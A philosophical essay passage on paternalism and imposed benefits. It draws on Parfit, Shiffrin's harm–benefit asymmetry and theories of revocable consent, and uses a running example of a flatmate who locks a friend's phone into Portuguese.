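Parfit's example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy's attitude to his older self resembles his attitude to other people, such as his friends' aged parents. Parfit compares future selves to future generations because neither can vote or defend themselves against what people do now. He argues that since it would be wrong to impose the risk of a premature and painful death on someone else, it is wrong to impose it on one's future self.

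He suggests two ways for morality to cover such acts. One is a general principle of beneficence, which implies that the boy acts wrongly because he increases total suffering, even if all of it is his own. The other is a special obligation to one's future self, like the obligations people have to their parents, pupils or patients.

Parfit thinks this strengthens the case for coercion. We have no general right to stop people from acting irrationally, but we may stop serious wrongdoing and often have a duty to do so. He says autonomy does not include a right to impose great harm on oneself for no good reason. He does not dispute the familiar objections that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake.

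This changes the argument about paternalism, because Mill's protection of individual choice applies to conduct that mainly affects the person who chooses. If the boy's older self counts as someone else, stopping the boy protects a third party, and the boy can't waive that party's claim by accepting the risk.

This does little to justify what the flatmate did, though. Ana had a reason to refuse, and her refusal exposed nobody to great harm. If her later self is like another person, the flatmate made her spend a miserable year learning a language for someone else. People don't usually think they may do that to a flatmate, however much the other person would enjoy knowing the language.

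### Protecting the earlier self from the later one

In the Child's Burden, a case from Parfit's discussion of distributive justice, a child bears a hardship and will benefit as an adult. A reductionist may doubt that the later benefit is enough to make the hardship fair to the child. The child has few direct ties to the adult and doesn't care what happens to him, so one might say that the benefit will go only to "his adult self". In that case, the adult's benefits may not compensate the child, or not fully. Parfit says that this could support requiring the benefit to be much greater than the burden before anyone imposes it.

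Parfit also describes a more extreme view, on which only the deep further fact could make compensation over time possible. If there is no such fact, nothing that happens later can compensate anyone for what happens now, even within the same life. Beautiful scenery might still compensate a climber for a freezing wind, since the climber experiences both at once, but a painless old age could not compensate anyone for an hour at the dentist. Parfit thinks both this view and its denial are defensible.

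A third line of thought goes the other way. If personal identity is less deep than people assumed, compensation, which depends on it, may matter less, and so may the distribution of burdens and benefits between people. Someone who gave distribution no weight at all would be a utilitarian. Parfit says that reductionism makes this position more plausible, but he does not think it forces anyone to accept it.

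### Can Parfit have both?

Stopping the boy for the sake of his older self is in tension with refusing to burden the child for the sake of the adult. Both arguments rely on the distance between an earlier and a later self, and both become stronger as connectedness falls. A paternalist therefore can't appeal to that distance in the first case and ignore it in the second. If Ana at fifty-five is remote enough to need protection from Ana at twenty-five, then her happiness at fifty-five doesn't fully compensate her younger self.

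One can accept both arguments by applying the rules that already hold between people to the stages of a life. We may stop a man from poisoning his neighbour without compensating him for the inconvenience, but we normally may not make him work for a year to improve the neighbour's social life. By the same reasoning, someone may stop the boy from smoking, but the flatmate may not lock Ana's phone.

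This combination depends heavily on the difference between harming a later self and failing to benefit her. Pensions are a hard case for it, because a worker who saves nothing leaves her older self poor without injuring her. Parfit's suggestion of a special obligation might cover this case, since parents can wrong their children by failing to provide for them as well as by hurting them. The obligation would then need some limit, or Ana could owe it to her later self to learn a language as well as to save for retirement.

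Anyone who gives distribution no weight cannot hold the combination, because for them only the total matters, and the lock is justified at +5 whoever receives the gain. But then the flatmate would have been equally justified in locking Ana's phone if this had taught Portuguese to a stranger. Anyone who defends him this way cannot also claim that it matters that Ana was the one repaid.

### Inequality between parts of lives

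Another argument for giving parts of lives their own claims doesn't need Parfit's view of identity. Egalitarians usually compare people's lives as wholes. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, describes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin that challenges this approach. For forty years one man is rich, healthy and loved while another is a sick and lonely beggar. Then they change places for another forty years. Their lives are equally good overall, but many people feel that something was wrong throughout.

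In *Equality and Time* (1989), the philosopher Dennis McKerlie defends a concern with this kind of inequality. On what he calls the simultaneous segments view, we should compare how well people are doing during the same period and minimise the total inequality across all periods. On this view, past inequality does not cancel present inequality, so the reversal in Temkin's example adds a second forty years of inequality to the first.

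On this view, Ana's later success does not erase the inequality between her and her flatmate during the locked year. But the locked year is then objectionable only because other people are better off during it. If everyone Ana knew had a locked phone too, the inequality among them might disappear, and Ana would be no less miserable.

Kappel's objection starts from a similar thought. He argues that such examples support giving priority to people who are badly off, rather than equality between parts of lives. The beggar's forty years are troubling because of how bad they are for him. Making the rich man miserable too would remove the inequality without helping anyone.

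Priority can apply within one life. Kappel imagines a choice between preventing a fall in someone's well-being tomorrow and giving her an equally large increase some days later. He expects people sympathetic to priority to prevent the fall. If we treat Ana's case the same way, each unit she loses in her bad year counts for more than a unit she gains in a good decade. The lock is no longer justified once a lost unit counts for more than 1.5 gained ones, because the 10 units she loses then outweigh the 15 she gains. That weighting seems heavy for a woman who is otherwise comfortable, but reasonable for someone who was already close to despair.

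Anyone who holds a view like McKerlie's also has to decide how long a segment is. Suppose that half of a group of retired people are poor from 65 to 75 and rich from 75 to 85, while the other half are rich first and then poor. The two halves are equal over the twenty years but very unequal in each decade, and it isn't obvious which period to use. In *Equality of when?*, Galanis and Veneziani prefer to compare corresponding segments, such as one person's youth with another's, even when these fall at different dates. That would at least compare Ana's twenties with other people's, but someone still has to decide when that segment of her life ends.

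### Why the whole person is the usual unit

If parts of a life can have moral claims, it is hard to limit those claims to parts as long as decades. *More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems* (Soriani and Tullio, 2026) discusses Mark Johnston's puzzle about a man who takes a gruelling Hungarian course before a trip to Budapest. Some philosophers think that people literally have parts in time, as they have parts in space. Johnston calls the shorter-lived, person-like parts "personites". Some of the man's personites exist only during the course, so they do the work and never see Budapest. He chose the course and enjoys the trip, but if his personites have moral claims, he has exploited many of them.

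In 2024, Montminy and Russo answered that even personites that exist only during the course can count as "going to be compensated", because they are psychologically continuous with later stages that enjoy the trip. Soriani and Tullio test this answer on a man who splits in two and later merges again, with only one half going to Budapest in between. They argue that the merged man would have two grounds for having been compensated, so a single reward might count twice. Requiring strong connectedness as well as continuity would block the second ground, but those personites would probably go uncompensated again.

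There is reason to doubt the original answer even without cases of people who split and merge. A personite (a person-like part of a longer life) that ended with the final exam can't enjoy anything that comes from its link to a man in Budapest. The better response is to deny that such parts have claims of their own. If they did, every evening class would wrong somebody, even the classes that people choose and love.

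Brink also defends his case for the whole person by arguing that the different stretches of a life have to share one body and cooperate to carry out long plans. Christine Korsgaard argues along similar lines from the unity of agency. Brink compares the person at a given moment to a nation's officials, who are only a few of its members but act for all of them. If Ana stands in that relation to her whole life, she also acts for her older self when she decides how to spend the year. This supports equal concern for her future, but it also makes her the one who decides.

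The debate about utilitarianism supports the same conclusion. Jeske (1993), in *Persons, compensation, and utilitarianism*, discusses Rawls's and Nozick's objection from the separateness of persons. That objection relies on a contrast between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. If each stretch of a life were as separate as a person, the contrast would disappear, and Nozick's dieter would be sacrificing one claimant for another when he refused dessert.

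Even someone who counts the parts separately doesn't have to give the earlier part a veto. Brink notes that concern for each part might lead only to impartiality between them, which could mean equal shares, for example, or priority for the part that is worst off. In either case, the earlier part would still have to consider the later one.

### When to count stages separately

A year of study is too short, and too closely tied to what follows, for the person who studied and the person who benefits to count as different people with separate claims. The student remembers the lectures, uses what she learned and can resent or appreciate the people who made her attend. The same is true of Ana's locked year. She remembers asking for the password, and she knows why she can read Portuguese. A judge should therefore accept the flatmate's claim that Ana was repaid, and explain what he did wrong on other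 grounds.

Severe dementia can be different because it weakens a person's ties to her own past and future. Suppose that a woman who forgets everything within minutes needs three months of painful physiotherapy to be able to walk a little in the fourth. She experiences each session as unexplained pain, and will remember none of it when she walks. The gain may still outweigh the pain and justify the treatment. But her doctors should give the pain more weight than they would for a patient who could look forward to walking, and should not assume that a slightly larger benefit later makes up for it. Someone in the early stages of the disease still has many ties to her recent past and near future, so there is much less reason to weigh the parts of her life separately.

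Conversion is a harder case because the convert usually remembers everything. Suppose a family pressures an atheist son into spending a year in a seminary, and he comes out devout and happy. Brink's *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) discusses the problem that temporal neutrality seems to make people subordinate their present ideals to ones they will hold later. Parfit's young Russian socialist asks his wife to regard him as someone else if he loses his ideals. But Steuwer points out that people who repent feel remorse because they recognise that they themselves did what they regret, so a person can reject his former self and still identify with him.

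The judge can treat the son's benefits differently. If the year in the seminary cured his drinking, that compensates him in terms he could have accepted before he went. His new joy in prayer is a real benefit to the man he has become, but it is much weaker compensation to the atheist he was, who would have seen it as a loss. The family can't avoid this problem by saying that they acted for the devout man, as if he were a separate person, because they would then have burdened the atheist for the sake of someone else's happiness.

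## Whether the benefit prevents a harm or only adds a good

The seminary could have benefited the atheist son by curing his drinking, which would remove something bad from his life, or by teaching him to love prayer, which would add something good. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that one may harm a person without her consent to save her from a greater harm, but not ordinarily to give her a further good, even one large enough to leave her better off overall.

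### Two broken arms

Shiffrin first describes an unconscious person who will die unless someone pulls her to safety, and the only way to do so will break her arm. Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuer may break it. Now suppose she is in no danger, but breaking her arm would somehow improve her. Singh, in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, quotes Shiffrin's examples of such improvements: a supernormal memory, a store of encyclopaedic knowledge, twenty more IQ points, or the ability to eat and drink immoderately without side effects. It seems wrong to break her arm for any of these. Shiffrin calls them pure benefits, meaning goods that neither remove nor prevent a harm.

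The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One may inflict a lesser harm on someone whom nobody can consult, in order to save her from a greater harm.
2. One may not inflict the same harm on her to give her a pure benefit, even if she would be better off overall.
3. In both cases she hasn't consented and stands to gain on balance, so neither fact explains why the verdicts differ.
4. The difference must lie in the kind of benefit. Preventing a harm can justify imposing one in a way that providing a pure benefit cannot.

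Shiffrin adds that the same person could reasonably choose to have her arm broken in exchange for a better memory, but that others must not make that choice for her, even if it would be a good one.

The third step is a little hasty, because the benefits in these cases also differ in size. Staying alive is worth more than an excellent memory, so perhaps the rescue is easier to justify only because its benefit is larger. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, concedes that comparing the sizes of harms and benefits is obscure and says she needs only rough comparisons. The pattern still seems to hold when the benefits are closer in size. A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm to save her foot, but it is much less clear that he may break it to give her a talent for which many people would trade a foot.

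She finds further support in T. M. Scanlon's example of people who would rather build a religious monument than eat properly. Outsiders who want to help may reasonably send food but decline to pay for the monument, even though the people may reasonably spend their own money on it. Since the outsiders impose nothing on anyone and may direct their help as they like, the greater urgency of preventing harm can't come only from people's right to refuse things.

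### Wealthy and Unlucky

In Shiffrin's best-known case, a man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who already have plenty, but he has no way of asking them. He makes a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and drops them from his plane. He takes care to miss people but knows that a cube could maim or kill someone. Most islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky is better off overall with the gold and the broken arm than with neither, but Wealthy still seems to owe him an apology and the cost of treating the arm.

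Shiffrin denies that a larger cube would have put things right. Unlucky's complaint is that Wealthy put him in danger without asking, when he was in no trouble, not that he got too little money for his arm. The complaint would still hold if the cube were worth $50 million. She also denies that the gold was compensation. Wealthy dropped it as a gift, and the other islanders got the same gift with their arms intact. If Unlucky's cube counts as payment for his injury, then he is the only one who got no gift.

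This case is less decisive than it looks, because someone who thinks harms and benefits trade off freely can agree that Wealthy should pay for the broken arm. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, gives the usual definition of compensation as making the victim as well off as he was before the harmful act, or as he would have been without it. If the harmful act was dropping the cube at all, Unlucky is already millions of dollars better off than compensation requires. If it was hitting him with the cube, the comparison is with a cube that lands a metre away and leaves him rich and unhurt, so Wealthy still has to pay for the arm. Ana can't make the same comparison, because her year of misreading messages was how she learned Portuguese, whereas the broken arm contributed nothing to Unlucky's wealth.

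A surgical case fits Ana better because the injury is the means to the benefit, as the locked year was. Shiffrin imagines a patient whose surgeon harmed her, without her consent, to give her a pure benefit. Shiffrin thinks the patient could demand compensation for the harm even if she is glad overall, but not if the surgeon had saved her from something worse. The case depends more on readers sharing this intuition, though, since there is no uninjured neighbour to compare her with.

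In 2021 an English court reached a verdict similar to Shiffrin's. The claimant, Evie Toombes, whose case McMahan discusses, has spina bifida and sued her mother's doctor for failing to advise her mother to take folic acid before conceiving. With that advice, her mother would have waited and had a different child, so Toombes would never have existed. Her life is well worth living, yet the judge held the doctor liable to her. McMahan objects that the judge did not explain how someone who accidentally benefits from a wrong can have a claim to damages. Unlucky's defenders need the same explanation, which Shiffrin looks for in the nature of harm.

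### A gap between a person's will and her life

Her examples of harm include broken limbs, disabilities, pain, significant losses and death. She thinks they all open a gap between a person's will and their life. Pain occupies a person's attention whether or not they want it to, and an injured limb stops them from doing what they have decided to do. They endure that part of their life instead of directing it. Lacking a pure benefit, such as a better memory, normally has no such effect. A person with an ordinary memory can still direct their life, and it is no less their own.

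On this account, choosing a burden differs from having someone impose it. Shiffrin says that willingly accepting a harm can partly, or perhaps entirely, close the gap. A woman who moves to Brazil and switches her phone to Portuguese as part of her own plan may have as many confusing mornings as Ana, but each of Ana's reminds her that the plan was someone else's.

In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) doubts that a clash with the will is either necessary or sufficient for harm. If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and mends it before you wake, he has harmed you without interfering with anything you willed. A parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud goes against the child's will but doesn't harm her. The first case is awkward for Shiffrin, whose own main cases involve unconscious patients. She could answer that people have standing wishes about their arms even while unconscious,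 but Rabenberg then describes a man so depressed that he has no wishes at all, and breaking his arm would still harm him. Shiffrin's account is probably better as an explanation of why many harms are so bad than as a definition of harm.

The patients and the islanders also differ from Ana in that nobody could ask for their consent. This limits how far the asymmetry can justify imposing a burden on an informed adult. As in Thomson's amputation case, a conscious patient's refusal can rule out even an operation that prevents a greater harm. Showing that a benefit prevents harm therefore removes one objection to imposing a burden on her, but her refusal remains another, and the flatmate faces both.

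Where nobody can ask, it is tempting to say that the person would have agreed. Shiffrin gives four factors that together weaken this appeal in the case of parents who decide to have a child:

1. No great harm will occur if they do nothing.
2. If they act, the resulting harms may be very severe.
3. The person they affect cannot escape her condition without high costs.
4. Their guess about what she would accept doesn't rest on any features of her in particular.

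The first and third count against the flatmate, because Ana was in no trouble and he kept the password. The harms of the year were real but far less severe than the worst harms in a life can be. The fourth does not count against him, because he knows Ana well, although the most relevant thing he knows about her is that she refused.

### What if harm is a comparison?

Many philosophers think that harming someone means making her worse off. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it; on the historical account, if it leaves her worse off than she was before. Feinberg, who held the counterfactual account, concluded that a rescuer who breaks someone's arm to save her life does not harm her, because she is better off overall.

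Shiffrin objects that both accounts treat harm and benefit as just opposite directions on one scale, so neither can explain why harm is more urgent. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, one person suffers a harm because she ends up at 421 instead of 422. Another gets a benefit because he ends up at 0 instead of −5, yet it would be odd to rush to the first person's aid.

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, defends the historical account. He agrees with Shiffrin that the rescuer harms the person whose arm he breaks, because he doesn't think a person's interests in her body, privacy, dignity and property add up to one overall interest in which gains cancel losses. But he thinks that a harm must involve some worsening, and he sees nothing strange in comparing people's condition with where they started. If one patient's severe schizophrenia becomes milder while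 another's mild schizophrenia becomes equally bad, whoever caused these changes has benefited the first patient and harmed the second, even though both are now in the same condition.

Perry also doubts that harm has priority just because it is harm. He gives priority to certain evils, such as illness, however they come about, and suspects that Shiffrin's examples depend largely on the distinction between acts and omissions. That distinction can't explain why the two broken-arm cases differ, because someone actively breaks an arm in both. The appeal to evils explains the difference better, but it leaves most of Shiffrin's position intact, because one still may break an arm to avert a serious evil but not to provide an improvement, whether or not we call the evil a harm.

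*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter by David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, defends the counterfactual account with the case of Suraj, who is unconscious and will lose a leg unless a surgeon removes his infected toe. DeGrazia and Millum think the surgeon should obviously operate, and that calling the amputation a harm adds nothing to the analysis. This is persuasive in Suraj's case, but the arm-breaking memory operation also leaves its patient better off than she would have been, so their account doesn't distinguish the two operations. They would have to condemn the memory operation on other grounds, such as the patient's rights. Shiffrin can add that calling the amputation a harm is useful even in Suraj's case, because it helps the surgeon remember that he needed a justification and should now relieve the pain.

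Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines a before-and-after comparison with the idea that being badly off is itself a harm, because neither alone classifies every case correctly. To judge an imposed burden, we need to know whether the person would otherwise face something bad enough to call for rescue. People who define harm differently can often agree about that, so we don't have to settle the definition first.

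### Parents, pinpricks and enormous gifts

Shiffrin's main subject was procreation, which also raises one of the most troubling objections to her asymmetry. Every child will suffer pain, illness and death. Creating a child doesn't save the child from anything, since the child would not otherwise have existed. If one may never impose serious harm on someone for pure benefits, ordinary parents seem to act wrongly. Shiffrin herself calls procreation morally problematic but not always impermissible, and holds that parents must undertake to share or relieve the burdens their children bear. Singh, who defends a similar principle, doubts that an offer of compensation can make the original act permissible.

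DeGrazia rejects the premise. According to Francis, in *Creation Ethics and the harms of existence*, he thinks that the lack of consent is at most a reason against acting, which other values can override, and that pure benefits may sometimes justify an imposed harm. He also distinguishes imposing harm on a child from exposing her to it. On his view, parents in good circumstances create someone who may experience both harms and great goods, but they don't inflict the harms themselves. Singh replies that exposing someone to harm still needs a justification. Either way, the distinction doesn't help the flatmate, who brought about the bad year directly and on purpose. DeGrazia's more general point, that pure benefits may sometimes justify harm, is harder to resist, because most people are surer that ordinary parents do nothing wrong than that pure benefits can never justify harm.

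Small harms also raise a problem for the asymmetry. If a pinprick would give a sleeping stranger a perfect memory for life, many people would let a doctor go ahead, or at least not mind much if he did. Singh avoids this case by restricting the principle to non-trivial harm. But it would be strange if a scratch were permissible for the sake of a perfect memory, while a slightly deeper scratch, just too deep to count as trivial, were forbidden however great the benefit.

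Shiffrin mentions a weaker version of the asymmetry that handles this better, in which a pure benefit can justify a harm but must be larger than a prevented harm would need to be. She also mentions the possibility that the benefactor must have a good motive and accept liability for the harm he causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a pure benefit counts for a quarter as much as a prevented harm of the same size. Ana's expected gain of 15 then counts for 3.75, well below her burden of 10, and even a certain gain of 25 would count for only 6.25. An enormous benefit could still justify the burden. Wealthy's critics might accept that a large enough cube justifies breaking the arm and still expect him to pay for the injury.

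The weaker version is easier to defend because it fits both the pinprick and the memory operation. Under it, an imposition that fails this check is harder to justify but not ruled out.

### Sorting four cases

A burden counts as preventing a harm if it removes or prevents a condition that the person would otherwise have been in, and that would give other people a strong reason to help her. The burden must also be clearly smaller than that harm. Shiffrin notes that lesser-harm justifications may fail if the two harms are close in size. Anything else the person gains is a pure benefit.

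| Case | Her life without the imposition | First sorting |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor vaccinates an unconscious patient who has just been exposed to a dangerous disease | She may well fall seriously ill | Prevents a harm |
| The flatmate locks Ana's devices in Portuguese | She lives comfortably in her own language | Pure benefit |
| The state makes a child attend school | She can't read or count, and misses much else besides | Some of each |
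| A brother gets a cellist dismissed so that she will retrain as a surgeon | She keeps playing and pays her bills | Pure benefit |

Vaccination is an easy case because almost every view counts a serious disease as bad, and a sore arm is a small burden compared with one. This holds even though catching diseases is natural. Shiffrin counts common illnesses, and even susceptibility to them, as harms. If the patient were awake and refused the vaccine for herself, it would still count as preventing a harm, but the doctor would also have to deal with her refusal.

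Some schooling seems to prevent a harm, and some seems only to add a good. DeGrazia counts education among a child's basic needs, and in *A reply to critics of Creation Ethics* (2015) he says that would-be parents must generally be able to expect to meet all of those needs. A child who never learns to read will later be unable to check a contract or the label on a medicine, which looks like a harm. Missing a second year of Latin is harder to describe as a harm. Singh raises an intermediate case, in which parents make a teenager stay in and study so that she can get into a good college. It may be more accurate to say that an evening of study is barely a harm at all, like being called in from the mud, than to say that the parents are preventing a harm. A burden in the broad sense, which includes any effort or restriction, need not be a harm in Shiffrin's sense, and her asymmetry applies fully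 only when it is.

Suppose one more compulsory school year imposes a burden of 10 units on a student, prevents later difficulties worth 6, and adds pure benefits worth 20. A simple sum gives 6 + 20 − 10 = +16. If only prevented harm can justify the year, the result is 6 − 10 = −4. If pure benefits count a quarter as much as prevented harm, it is 6 + 5 − 10 = +1. Whether a fairly ordinary policy is justified can therefore depend on how much pure benefits count, which is disputed, and someone who wants a particular answer has a motive to reclassify a few units of pure benefit as prevented harm, or the reverse.

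### Moving the baseline

The simplest way to move them is to say that lacking the benefit is itself a harm. The flatmate can describe Ana as "cut off from 200 million people". The cellist's brother can say that he saved her from wasting her talents. These descriptions make a pure benefit look like the prevention of a harm, though nothing about either woman has changed.

Shiffrin can't rule this out, because she thinks that ordinary inabilities can be harms and that whether they are often depends on context. Deafness is often a harm in a mostly hearing community, she says, but perhaps wasn't one on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where hearing people widely used sign language. Frances Kamm and the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen worry that her approach counts too many things as harms. According to Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that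 an act is only better or worse than some particular alternative, so no act harms or benefits anyone in itself. Eggleston defends the standard account against him. If Norcross is right, whoever picks the alternative decides whether a benefit prevents a harm or only adds a good, which is a good reason not to leave that choice to the person who wants to impose the burden.

Reclassifying a benefit as preventing a harm is legitimate when the facts of the person's life have changed, not just the description of them. If Ana had already moved to Lisbon, couldn't understand her doctor and was missing medical appointments, her lack of Portuguese would be a serious inability, and learning the language would prevent harm. While she lives in her own city, the only new thing is her flatmate's phrase. Similarly, if playing were destroying the cellist's hands, a change of career might save them.

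Describing the person's condition without mentioning the benefit, and then asking whether a stranger in that condition would need help, can also help show whether the benefit prevents a harm. People raise money to help children who can't read, but not to help most of the world's people, who speak no Portuguese. The test will sometimes mislead because people get used to common harms, so its result should be a reason to examine the case more closely, not a substitute for doing so.

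Finally, the same standard must apply to the burden. If missing out on friendships in Portuguese is a harm, then so is a year of missing out on friendships in one's own language because one can't read the messages. This especially weakens the case made by the cellist's brother. Shiffrin allows that losing something a person has built her life and her idea of herself around can be a harm, even if never having had it would not be. So losing the orchestra may well harm a woman who has played in it for twenty years, although never becoming a surgeon is no harm to someone who doesn't want to be one.

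## Whether she agreed beforehand or would have agreed

Neither Ana nor the cellist agreed to what someone else did for her good. People usually ask for someone's consent to protect that person from losing out, so it isn't obvious why consent should matter when the person who bears the burden also ends up better off overall.

### Why repayment might not be enough

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known reason in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. Kant argues that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way, and so cannot share the end for which the borrower uses him. The wrong is more than the lender's loss, because even if the borrower later won a lottery and paid back double, he would still have used the lender in a plan that worked only while the lender didn't know about it.

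The flatmate hid nothing from Ana, and he aimed at her good, an end she presumably shares. But he made her serve a more particular end, becoming a Portuguese speaker, which she had considered and rejected. Onora O'Neill, a Kantian philosopher, argues that people have a genuine chance to consent to a proposal only if they could also stop or change it by refusing. Ana refused, and the lock went on anyway. The Kantian reason still allows helping people who can't answer. An unconscious patient cannot agree to an operation, but she almost certainly shares its end, her survival.

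In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks a more practical question, whether others may cross it without her permission as long as they compensate her. Ana received far more than compensation requires, so a general rule allowing people to cross and compensate would have allowed what the flatmate did.

Nozick gives three reasons against a general permission, and they don't all help Ana. The first is that full compensation only returns the victim to where she would have been, so the crosser keeps all the gains, whereas someone whose permission he needed could have bargained for a share. This doesn't help Ana, because her flatmate kept nothing. The second is that if people could break arms as long as they paid compensation, everyone would live in fear, including the many people whose arms were never broken and who would therefore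 be paid nothing. People would also be uneasy if any friend who expected a good result could take over their phones, though this is a better objection to a general permission than to a single exception. The third reason, which is close to Kant's, is that such a system lets people use one another as means and leaves everyone's plans open to arbitrary disruption. This applies to Ana, whose modest plans for the year came to nothing.

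Nozick thinks compensation may sometimes be enough to permit a crossing without prior consent, where reaching the person beforehand is impossible or too costly, though he admits he has found no precise principle. But the flatmate only had to cross the hall to ask Ana, and he already knew her answer. Her agreement could have made the crossing permissible, since Nozick holds that a person may let others do anything to her unless she owes it to a third party not to.

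### An earlier yes and a present no

Suppose Ana did agree, but some time ago. In January she tells her flatmate that she wants to learn Portuguese, that she always gives up, and that he must keep the password until December whatever she says later. In March she asks for it back.

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, argues that a person's present answer normally takes priority over earlier and later ones. In one of his cases, Alfred has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve that morning and cancels. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and regrets it, but is still not permitted to pierce the ear. In another case, Bethany tells someone he can take a short cut across her lawn, then withdraws the offer because she wrongly blames him for the disappearance of her garden gnome. He can prove his innocence and knows that she will change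 her mind, but until she does, he must stay off the lawn.

Almost everyone agrees about these cases, yet they are surprisingly hard to explain. Dougherty rejects the explanation that respecting Alfred's autonomy means doing what he wants now, because Alfred's earlier decision was just as much his own, and nobody thinks a promise limits a person's autonomy merely because he made it in the past. The explanation also can't be that each stage of a life can decide only for itself, because then Alfred's promises wouldn't bind his later stages either.

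Dougherty instead compares the consequences of different rules. A rule that people could never withdraw their consent would help those who expect to lose their nerve, but it would also hold everyone to any consent they gave carelessly. A man who once told his boyfriend that he could enter his home whenever he liked would have to put up with the visits even after the two became enemies. The rule would also be harder to follow, because people would have to remember exactly what someone agreed to last month, sometimes after several drinks, when they could otherwise ask her what she wants now. If consent can be withdrawn, people can still bind themselves, for example by promising to mow an enemy's lawn for a year if they back out.

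This explains well why people have the rule. But, like the balancer's defence of a firm rule against overruling adults, it doesn't explain what Ana could hold against someone who broke it to her benefit. Dougherty leaves open which larger moral theory should complete his explanation. A contractualist theory better explains Ana's complaint, since it treats the rule as something people owe to each other.

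Dougherty allows two exceptions. Some contracts transfer rights for a fixed period, so a landlord can't evict a tenant as soon as the landlord regrets the lease. And a refusal counts only if it is well formed, meaning the person is in a suitable state of mind when she gives it. If a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because pain and fear have overwhelmed the patient's judgement.

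Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, thinks the surgeon would be violating the patient. Her main case comes from a real video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a hundred-metre rope. She says repeatedly that she doesn't want to jump and doesn't want her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her. He assures her that he won't, then pushes her and laughs. Viewers called him a monster. But Jessica told an interviewer that earlier the same day she had asked him to push her if she couldn't jump. She was also glad that he had, though Sun denies that being glad afterwards can make the push consensual.

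Sun gives two arguments that Clayton wronged Jessica. The first is that to consent irrevocably, Jessica would need to know what she herself will be like at the edge, as well as what canyon swinging is like. Sun compares her to a woman who tries on a dress and agrees to wear it, unaltered, in a year. The woman may know everything about the dress but not whether she will be pregnant by then. This argument seems to prove too much. Sun limits her claim to consent about people's bodies, but nothing in the argument is specific to bodies, and people who take out mortgages don't know what they will be like in ten years either. The argument works better as a reason to distrust long, open-ended commitments.

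Sun's other argument does depend on the body. As she understands autonomy, it gives priority to what a person endorses when calm. Bodily integrity concerns how a person experiences her body at the moment, and she can need to protect it even when she is too frightened to choose well. Sun imagines a woman who tells her family to get her into hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, even against her will. When they do, she begs them to let her out. Sun thinks they act rightly, but that they feel something like guilt, which is appropriate because they have infringed her bodily integrity. Sex is an even clearer case. If someone agrees to it in advance, knowing she will be afraid, and then finds she is too afraid to go on, a partner who continues commits rape, and his act seems worse the more frightened she is.

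This is convincing about sex and the cliff, but it hardly applies to a locked phone. Sun accepts that consent about property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present. A flatmate who keeps Ana's password in March because she asked him to in January isn't touching her.

### Odysseus and the Russian

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him, however much he begs. Hardly anyone thinks the crew should untie him when he begs, and Dougherty can agree that they shouldn't, because the song has driven Odysseus mad.

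The philosopher Andy Egan changed the story to remove the madness. His Subtle Sirens leave Odysseus calm and rational but shift his preferences, so that he would now rather stay and listen than go home. In a show of hands at a philosophy conference, 27 people thought the crew could keep him tied up and 10 thought they couldn't. Dougherty sides with the 10 and says the crew are by then effectively kidnapping a rational man. The vote was casual and proves little, and some of the 27 may have been thinking of Odysseus's wife and son, to whom he owes something whatever he now prefers.

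In Parfit's case of the Nineteenth Century Russian, the change is slower and involves no magic. A young socialist who will inherit vast estates signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and because he expects his ideals to fade, he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. In middle age he does. Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from their commitments to him, whatever the terms of those commitments. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. So if the wife thinks her husband is of sound mind, she can regard herself as still bound only if she believes that she made her promise, in some sense, to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release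 her.

Her attitude is understandable, but it is a poor model for holding people to their old instructions. Like the son who went to the seminary, the husband can reject his earlier self without having become a different person. She would also be refusing for the peasants' sake or out of loyalty to the young man, not for the good of the husband who now wants his land. Even if she may refuse him the land, it doesn't follow that she may hold him to a diet he chose at twenty-five.

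### When an earlier instruction can bind

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, describes a more ordinary version of the problem, in which many American states let gamblers put themselves on a list of people whom casinos must turn away. When he wrote, New Jersey offered terms of one year, five years or life, and nobody could withdraw early. If a gambler on the list got in anyway, the casino confiscated any winnings and did not refund his losses.

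Husak imagines a man called Smith who puts himself on a list that bars him from gambling for life, perhaps only because his wife has threatened to leave him if he gambles. She leaves anyway, he marries someone who doesn't mind gambling, and years later he asks to place a modest bet. Feinberg would hold Smith to the list if Smith joined it fully voluntarily, because Feinberg thinks a sovereign person can give up the right to change his mind. Husak finds this too strong, since people are bad at predicting what they will want in unfamiliar circumstances. Young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but many want to go on living once they become disabled.

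Eric's case is easier. He drives to a party and gives his keys to his friend Jill, asking her not to return them if he gets drunk. When he is drunk and demands them, she should keep them. His case differs from Smith's in several ways, which suggest four conditions under which someone may follow an earlier instruction in the face of a present refusal:

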